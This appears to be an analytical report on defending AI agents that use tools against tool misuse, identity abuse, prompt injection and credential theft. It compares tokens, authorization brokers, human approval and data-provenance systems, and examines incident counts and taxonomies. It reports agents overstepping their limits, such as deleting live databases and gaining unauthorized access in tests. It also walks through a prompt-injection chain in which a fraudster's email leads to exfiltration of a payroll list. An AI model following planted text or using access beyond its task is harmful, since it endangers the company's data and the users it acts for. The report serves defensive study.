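| Where the check runs | What it sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and the values | It may not know that the values came from the invitation, and it misses calls that take another route |
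| Around the email tool | The recipient | It can't tell this message from one the user asked for |
| At the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | It has to refuse all outside email or allow this one |
| In the software that coordinates the agents | The task and the source of the data | It misses calls that bypass this software |

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks because checks near the model have more information about the task, but those near the service are harder to bypass.

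An outside check stops Dana's payroll request only if its rules include her permissions. It would probably allow the deletion, because Dana is allowed to delete supplier records, including Northgate Packaging's. The company could add a rule against deleting any supplier it has paid in the past year. That rule would catch this mistake if the company had paid Northgate recently, but someone would have to anticipate the mistake to write the rule.

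### Short-lived tokens and delegation records

The company could also replace the assistant's permanent key with tokens that each cover one task. When Dana asks about March invoices, the authorization server would issue a token that lets the assistant read those invoices for ten minutes. The token would be useless to an outsider who finds it in a backup the next day, but one who copies it immediately could read the March invoices until it expires, unless the token is bound to the assistant's software.

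The assistant needs some credential to request these tokens, and that credential could become the new permanent key. Surapani and colleagues suggest using a credential that proves which program is making the request but permits no other action. The server would issue permission to act only after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested call.

A token's expiry time only roughly matches the end of a task. With a ten-minute limit, the token keeps working for eight minutes if Dana cancels after two, but expires before the assistant finishes if the job takes eleven. Expiry also doesn't protect Northgate Packaging, because a deletion takes less than a second.

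A token can also record who is acting for whom. In OAuth token exchange, a standard since 2020, a program presents a token it holds and receives a new one for the next service. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the new token records the chain of delegation. Here it would show the finance database that the accounts assistant is acting for Dana. The assistant needs its own identity for this, because a shared account would not show which agent made the request. Separate identities also let the company disable one agent without stopping the others.

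Token exchange is the most direct defense against the payroll request. The database can apply the shared-permissions rule, find that Dana may not read payroll, and refuse. But it must check the permissions itself, because the record alone doesn't block the request. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, token exchange also only partly supports narrowing permissions at each step and doesn't protect against replay. If an outsider replays an unbound token, the log may attribute the outsider's queries to Dana and the assistant.

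The record would not stop the outside email if Dana is allowed to send email, because the assistant really is working for her. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a delegation from proof that the person intended a particular effect. They doubt that more cryptography can prove intent, because a model has to interpret the person's request before acting on it.

Few organizations seem to have even a basic record linking agents' actions to a human sponsor. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which 28% of organizations said they could trace actions this way in all their environments.

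### A broker under attack

Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of these defenses in an authorization broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools, and then attacked it. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and tested whether the agent could still exceed its delegated authority. This standard is stricter than counting how often a model resists planted text, and the results don't depend on which model is used.

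The ordinary setup used for comparison gave the main agent one broad bearer token, copied that token to every other agent, and let the model decide what was permitted. Four kinds of attack succeeded against it: a confused deputy, a replayed token, an agent exceeding its task's permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. This is unsurprising, since the setup had no independent check that could have stopped them.

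To find out whether real products do better, they ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analyzed MCP's authorization specification. The three frameworks had no built-in protection against any of the four attacks. MCP had partial protection against replay and none against the other three.

The broker is about 160 lines of Python. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. It checks every tool call against that token and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also cancels the tokens derived from it.

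The broker stopped all four attacks, along with 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the ordinary setup. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

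The 11 directed attacks are better evidence than the 200,000 forgeries, which any sound signature scheme should reject. The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 mostly reflects the sizes of the simulated company and the subtasks. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the underlying principle that what a compromised agent can reach depends on its task, however many tools the company adds.

The tests used no live model and didn't measure legitimate work, so they don't show how often the broker wrongly causes tasks to fail. Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the broker's code, and their employer sells a related product. The broker treats an action as a tool and a resource, such as "delete" and "supplier records", so it can't distinguish one Northgate from the other unless someone divides the resource more finely. It blocks a confused deputy only when the attacker's goal is outside the delegated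 task.

A well-designed defense also does little good unless it is installed correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

### Human approval

Of the defenses here, only a person might notice that Northgate Packaging and Northgate Paper are different companies. If the assistant lists the records it plans to delete, Dana has a fair chance of catching the mistake among six names, but probably not among 400.

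According to Surapani and colleagues, a prompt that only reads "Allow this action?" gives a person too little information to decide. They want it to show the operation, the recipient, the data involved, the limits of the task and the sources that influenced the request. They also want it to let the person edit the values or approve the action once. Dana might then see that an unknown sender's message had prompted the outside email.

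Approval helps with the payroll request only if the approver has authority over payroll, so Dana's own approval isn't enough. It also doesn't stop an outsider who replays a token, because the outsider's query never reaches the approval screen.

People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* ("The collapse of faith in human-in-the-loop: how NIST thinks AI agents should be run") summarizes a NIST warning that users may come to approve requests by reflex, as they do with repeated login prompts. If the assistant asks for 300 approvals a day and Dana spends 20 seconds on each, that takes her 100 minutes a day. NIST mentions an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and software stops the agent if it departs from it.

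Surapani and colleagues suggest letting low-risk reads proceed, adding automatic checks for medium-risk operations, and asking a person to approve outside messages, payments and deletions. This would suit an agent that mostly reads. The accounts assistant mostly handles outside messages and payments, so its users would face many prompts unless the company also exempted routine cases. These arguments are based on design, and Surapani and colleagues regard the right number of prompts as an open research question.

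### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, restricts what untrusted text can influence. It turns the user's request into a plan before that text can affect the steps, and a special interpreter then carries out the plan. Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to tell a paper supplier when its March invoice will be paid. The plan is to look up the invoice, write a message and send it to the supplier's address on file. A fraudster's email can't add a step that collects bank details, even if it persuades a model that reads it.

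CaMeL also attaches labels to data that restrict where the data may go. FIDES, another 2025 system, labels data by how confidential it is and how trusted its source is, and applies fixed rules to the labels. Under such rules, the company could let the assistant read bank details and send email but block any message that contains bank details. This addresses harmful sequences of calls that are missed when each call is checked separately.

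This approach makes the assistant less flexible. If Dana says, "Do whatever the supplier asks in his last email", the steps depend on the email, so the assistant can't make a useful plan before reading it. A rule that bank account numbers must come from the company's supplier list would block payments to a fraudster's account, but also the first payment to a genuine new supplier. Surapani and colleagues describe a simpler rule, under which an agent that reads untrusted content loses permission to change anything until someone authorizes it again. The accounts assistant would lose that permission almost as soon as it opened the mailbox.

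Labels can also get lost when data is summarized or stored in memory, since the words change but the information remains. Surapani and colleagues consider tracking data through these changes an unsolved problem. Labels also don't help with an honest mistake like the Northgate deletion, because both records are genuine company data and Dana's own request authorized the deletion.

Untrusted Content Masking, a later method (2026) for agents that browse the web, hides from the model the parts of a page that outsiders may have written. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, its developers acknowledge that false data can still steer a model even if it contains no instruction. Dantuluri and Sundi consider these methods complementary to their own broker, because tracking limits which data can influence an action, while the broker's authorization limits what an agent can do if an attacker has taken control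 of it.

### The defenses compared

In the table, "measured" means that researchers tested the effect, including in simulations, and "argued" means that the entry is inferred from how the defense works.

| Defense | Tool misuse | Agent identity abuse | Prompt injection | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and narrower tools | Limits the damage (argued) | Limits what borrowed authority can reach (argued) | Limits the actions that planted text can cause (measured) | No help if the thief bypasses the tools (argued) |
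| Authorization outside the model | Blocks calls that break a written rule (measured) | Works if the rules cover each user (argued) | Blocks forbidden actions but not the injection (measured) | No help if the thief bypasses the check (argued) |
| Short-lived tokens for one task | Limit the available operations (argued) | Stop authority from long outlasting its task (argued) | Limit what planted text can reach (argued) | Shorten the time a copy works (argued) |
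| Separate identity for each agent | Improves the record only (argued) | Makes borrowed authority easier to detect (argued) | Improves the record only (argued) | Lets the company disable one agent (argued) |
| Delegation records | Improve the record only (argued) | Stop the payroll request if the service checks both names (argued) | Little help if the user may perform the act (argued) | Little help without token binding (argued) |
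| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Confines a compromised agent to its task (measured) | Blocks authority beyond the delegation (measured) | Blocks actions outside the task (measured without a live model) | Blocks replay unless the thief also has the program's identity (measured) |
| Human approval | Catches errors that the person notices (argued) | Works if the approver has the authority (argued) | Catches attacks that the person notices (argued) | No help if the thief bypasses the prompt (argued) |
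| Tracking where data came from | Blocks forbidden flows but not honest mistakes (argued) | Little help with an open request from a user (argued) | Prevents untrusted text from directing protected actions (measured) | No help (argued) |

A defense can be "measured" without having proved itself in daily use. Surapani and colleagues classify the strongest evidence for data tracking as an evaluated prototype, meaning that researchers have built and tested such systems. There is little evidence on how often defenses make legitimate tasks fail, beyond Mellafe Zuvic's small control test, in which ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls.

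### Three architectures compared

Surapani and colleagues rated three architectures against seven requirements to see how much protection a company can get from existing products and standards. The first is an MCP tool server with OAuth inside one organization. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. The third is a workflow in which an agent at one company delegates to an agent at another.

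| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action traces back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation is explicit | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority narrows at each hand-off | None | None | None |
| The task limits the combined use of information | None | None | None |
| Permission ends when it should | Substantial | Substantial | None |
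| An independent check can stop a call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant records support an audit | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings come from specifications and official documentation, not from audits of working systems. The two-company column has the weakest evidence, because Surapani and colleagues assembled that case themselves and assumed that the companies share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs. The column's low ratings follow largely from those assumptions.

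The "none" ratings in the other columns are more informative. Surapani and colleagues trace the failure to narrow authority to a common cause: agents pass on a credential without a description of the task. In Bedrock, one agent calls another with a role's permissions rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated. The "substantial" rating for tracing actions also needs a caveat, because the record identifies the agent's role but not the human sponsor. If the company ran the accounts assistant this way and gave its role access to payroll, Dana's request would still succeed unless the company also checked her permissions.

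No mechanism in the review fully limits how an assistant combines information. An assistant with access to a calendar, email and contacts might work out that two people are negotiating a merger, even though the user was allowed to read each item.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining MCP's gradual requests for permission with Bedrock's identities and logs, then adding an independent check of each call's values and history. For a single agent with a fixed set of tools, they consider identity and runtime checks essential and auditing important. They would add the other protections as the system grows.

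### NIST's work on agent identity

Official guidance on such combinations so far includes principles but no tested design. NIST started with a February 2026 concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

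On 27 August, NIST published a post on weak identity practices that companies carry over to agents, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive permissions. In it, NIST wrote that "model-only" guardrails were not yet fully equipped to solve agents' security problems. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply more to the replayed token than to the payroll request.

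The main result so far is the set of ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. As Biometric Update summarizes them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. People should get involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and fixed access decisions.

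NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the center responsible, is reviewing feedback as it arrives and has not set a deadline.

Other standards work is also unfinished. In August, Surapani and colleagues found that AIMS, a proposal for agent authentication and authorization, covered more of the problem than any other document. It was an individual draft, and no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth, had adopted it.

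### Does least privilege solve the problem?

Many of these defenses apply least privilege, but giving an agent only the permissions its task requires does not guarantee that it is safe. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and it explains most of what Dantuluri and Sundi measured.

To see where the principle stops helping, let *T* be the set of permissions a task requires and *H* the set that a harmful act requires. Perfect least privilege gives the agent exactly *T*, so it prevents the harm only if

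*H* ⊄ *T*,

meaning that the harmful act needs at least one permission that the task doesn't. When Dana asks for a summary of invoices, emailing bank details to a stranger needs permission to send email, which a summary doesn't require. Least privilege stops the outside email. When she asks the assistant to delete duplicates, deleting Northgate Packaging needs exactly the permission that the task needs. Least privilege can't stop it.

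The company could apply the principle more strictly by replacing the permission to "delete supplier records" with permission to delete only six particular records. That would protect Northgate Packaging, but someone would first have to identify the six duplicates, which is the task Dana gave the assistant. Sometimes a simple independent rule can help identify duplicates, such as requiring that two records share a tax number before either counts as one. Where no such rule exists, someone would have to do the task by hand to write the exact permission.

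The set *T* may also be unknown when the task begins. If Dana says, "Find out why we paid Northgate twice and fix it", the assistant may need only to correct an entry, or it may need to read bank statements, write to the supplier or request a refund. The task fails if the company grants too few permissions, but granting every permission the task might need leaves the assistant with some it probably won't use.

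Granting permissions step by step avoids having to guess at the start which ones an agent will need, but if whoever judges each permission request relies on the model's explanation, a fraudster's email can influence the decision. PAuth, a research system from 2026, instead derives permissions from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user's request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated one may ask for more than the user intended. They want tests of least privilege to report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

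Least privilege limits how far a failure can spread, but the agent can still make mistakes within those limits. An assistant confined to supplier records can't delete payroll, however badly it misreads a request. To protect the supplier records, the company needs a way to undo mistakes, such as a backup that no credential within the assistant's reach can delete. A backup can't recall an email or reliably recover a payment, so those actions need a check before they happen.

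## How common the incidents are and how frameworks sort them

A company deciding how much to spend on such checks would want to know how often agents misuse their tools or authority. Most available figures measure something else, such as how many employees remember an incident or how many incidents someone chose to disclose.

### What 1Password's respondents reported

The most specific survey figures come from 1Password, which sells password managers and access-control software. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US companies with at least 250 staff, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half of the respondents worked in IT or security and half in software development or engineering.

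In 1Password's survey, 47% of the developers said that an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content, such as a web page or an email. 1Password didn't ask how often this had happened or what resulted, so opening an unnecessary web page would count the same as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

The figure is a share of developers, not of tasks. If developers use agents heavily, it can be high even when failures are rare. Suppose every developer had given agents 1,000 tasks involving outside content, and each task carried the same independent risk *p*. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.47 gives a *p* of about 0.06%, or one task in 1,600.

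Of all respondents, 27% said that their company had suffered a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities, compared with 33% of developers who use agents. Non-human identities include API keys and service accounts, and companies created most of these before they had agents. The figures may therefore include incidents in which no agent took part, such as the Salesloft Drift data theft. Agents also may not have caused the extra incidents among developers who use them, because companies that adopt agents may run more automated software of other kinds.

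Identity breaches are common with or without agents. Security Management reports that in a Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders, 71% said their organization had suffered at least one in the previous 12 months.

1Password's finding that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organizations is closer to agent identity abuse, but Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access. A third of the IT and security staff surveyed didn't know how many agents or non-human identities their company used. 1Password also has a commercial interest in worrying answers. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 1Password is building a product that links each credential it issues to an agent and to the person who authorized it. The answers may still be accurate, and 1Password published its questions and sample. The survey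 is reasonable evidence that many developers have seen agents follow planted text, but weak evidence of how often agents cause breaches.

### Counts of disclosed incidents

Incident catalogs count events rather than survey answers, but they include only events that someone notices and makes public. Many companies would struggle to notice incidents caused by agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under people's identities. If an AI accounts assistant pays the wrong supplier under a clerk's identity, the company may record the error as the clerk's.

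Some kinds of incident are more likely to be disclosed than others. The public learned of the PocketOS deletion from the company's founder, of the Kiro outage from employees who spoke to a newspaper, and of BodySnatcher from a company that sells protection against such flaws. A business that recovers a duplicate payment has no comparable reason to publish. Disclosure also makes careful organizations look worse. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a developer that skipped such a review would have had no break-ins to report.

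That review is unusual because it gives both the number of failures and the number of test runs. Claude gained unauthorized access in six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The institute counted a wider range of actions and used different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which models are safer. Agents in both sets of tests were assigned to attack computer systems, so neither rate applies to an assistant that pays invoices.

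Most catalogs have no such denominator, and their totals depend heavily on what they include. The Agent Incident Registry described earlier lists 487 events. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, lists 7,725, but it mixes real incidents with research and includes deepfakes and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Some of its entries were only classified automatically. Mixing different kinds of event can make a headline total misleading. Enkrypt AI, a security company, goes further in its *Agent Incident Registry* and argues that counts from a mixed list mean nothing, but users can still filter such a list if its labels are accurate.

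Counts of software flaws can overstate harm, because a flaw may never harm anyone. BodySnatcher, for example, has an entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities but no recorded exploitation. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that 99 entries for MCP-related software appeared in the list in 2025. That number depends on how many people were looking for flaws in the new software as well as how many flaws it had.

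### How OWASP ranks risks

OWASP's agentic list, the source of ASI02 and ASI03, is based mainly on expert judgment. According to OWASP (2025), a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. Sotiropoulos names Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's NCSC among the organizations that took part in a public consultation. He says the aim was to combine real incidents with expert views.

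Neither his slides nor OWASP's announcements give votes, weights or scores to explain the order of the entries, so the higher ranking of tool misuse is not evidence that it is more common than identity abuse. The launch announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues names a real incident or demonstration for six of the ten entries, but not for identity abuse.

OWASP used quantitative data for the first time in the 2026 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers rated 6,639 of them, or 86%, as detailed enough to sort. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%.

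With those weights, a risk can rank high on votes even if the incident data offer little support for it. Suppose a risk could get up to ten points from voters and up to ten from the incident data. A risk with ten points from voters and none from the data would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. It would rank above a risk with six points from voters and ten from the data, which would score 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.0.

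Prompt injection similarly stayed in first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incident numbers alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same explanation could defend any risk that experts had overrated, and the incident data can't settle which is true. In 2025, Adversa AI attributed 35% of real-world AI security incidents to simple prompts. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from how each defined and collected its cases.

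The change most relevant to tool misuse and identity abuse is the rise of excessive agency to third place. In a statement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity says that votes and incident data agree most clearly on this risk. That agreement is better support than votes alone, though Zenity sells products that address the risk. Excessive agency overlaps with both threats, so its rise doesn't show how common each one is separately.

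### Consequence, technique and failure mode

OWASP's agentic list comes closest to sorting incidents by consequence, since tool misuse and identity abuse describe what an agent does with its authority. But the list also has entries for how an attacker gets in (supply-chain vulnerabilities) and how a fault spreads (cascading failures). One incident can easily involve all three and so belong under three entries.

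MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, sorts them by what the attacker does. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a more focused complement to ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalog of attackers' behavior. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques for agents, including one for taking credentials from an agent's configuration and one called Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Zenity, which worked with MITRE on these additions, explains that in the latter the attacker prompts an agent to send data out through a tool that can write data, such as one that sends email or updates customer records.

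In the same update, MITRE renamed a technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits tool misuse better because an attacker can misuse a tool without compromising it.

Sorting by technique helps defenders see where one measure would block several attacks. MITRE (2026) looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on by mapping attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS. The approach works less well for events without an attacker, such as the Replit deletion or Dana's question about a salary if she asked it in good faith, because an analyst has no adversary's technique to record.

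Microsoft's taxonomy starts from the ways a system can fail. For the first version, in April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find weaknesses) carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, according to the company's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The second version, in June 2026, added seven failure modes. One is goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to achieve without taking full control of it. Another is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent gives a false identity or claims permissions it lacks, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check. Microsoft compares this to a confused deputy attack that uses natural language instead of system calls.

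The frameworks also differ in how specific their categories are. Microsoft has a category for abuse of MCP and plugins, while ATLAS, according to the security company Akto, has no technique named for MCP and covers such attacks under broader headings. An analyst who searched ATLAS for "MCP" could wrongly conclude that MITRE had ignored the problem.

Frameworks can use the same term for different sets of cases. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection vulnerabilities as tool misuse and puts confused deputies under access control. A rise in "tool misuse" under this scheme could consist entirely of cases that OWASP would classify as goal hijack.

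### One theft with eleven labels

Suppose the company has replaced its accounts assistant with an orchestrator and a finance agent. Dana asks the orchestrator to summarize the week's supplier email. A fraudster's message leads the orchestrator to request the payroll list from the finance agent and to claim that the payroll manager wants it. The finance agent doesn't verify the claim before it reads payroll with its own service account and returns the list, which the orchestrator emails to the fraudster.

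| Step | OWASP's agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | Microsoft's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator follows the fraudster's text | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | LLM Prompt Injection | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking |
| The finance agent accepts the false claim and reads payroll | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07); Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Inter-agent trust escalation |
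| The orchestrator emails the list | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Goal hijacking, as in the first step |

The loss of one payroll list has four labels from OWASP, four from ATLAS and three from Microsoft. Some of these labels describe the same act. ATLAS, for example, classifies the finance agent's single query as both tool use and data collection. OWASP's ASI03 and ASI07 both apply only because the finance agent did not verify who wanted the payroll list.

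OWASP's list for language-model applications could add three more labels to the theft: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that one OWASP list covers models used as components of an application and the other covers models that act with tools. Many incidents fit both descriptions, and OWASP advises readers to use both lists. Doing so helps readers find risks, but anyone who adds up entries from both lists will count the theft seven times.

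Counting incidents once per label can greatly inflate totals. If 60 of 100 incidents have one label, 30 have two and 10 have four, there are 60 + 60 + 40 = 160 labels, so a report that adds up its categories overstates the number of incidents by 60%. If 40 of those incidents involve tool misuse, it appears in 40% of incidents but makes up only 25% of labels. Readers could mistake one percentage for the other if a chart doesn't specify which it shows.

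Giving each incident a single label avoids inflating the total but hides part of what happened. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the Replit deletion only under Rogue Agents (ASI10), the entry for agents that depart from their intended goals. A count of tool misuse based on their examples would omit the Replit agent, even though it used its permitted database access to delete live data.

A catalog also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. Anthropic's disclosure could count as one report, three victims or six test runs. The Drift theft could count as one campaign or more than 700 potentially affected organizations. If a catalog counted Anthropic's case by report and Drift by organization, stolen tokens would look hundreds of times more common than agents that break into other companies, even though the catalog had recorded one event of each kind.
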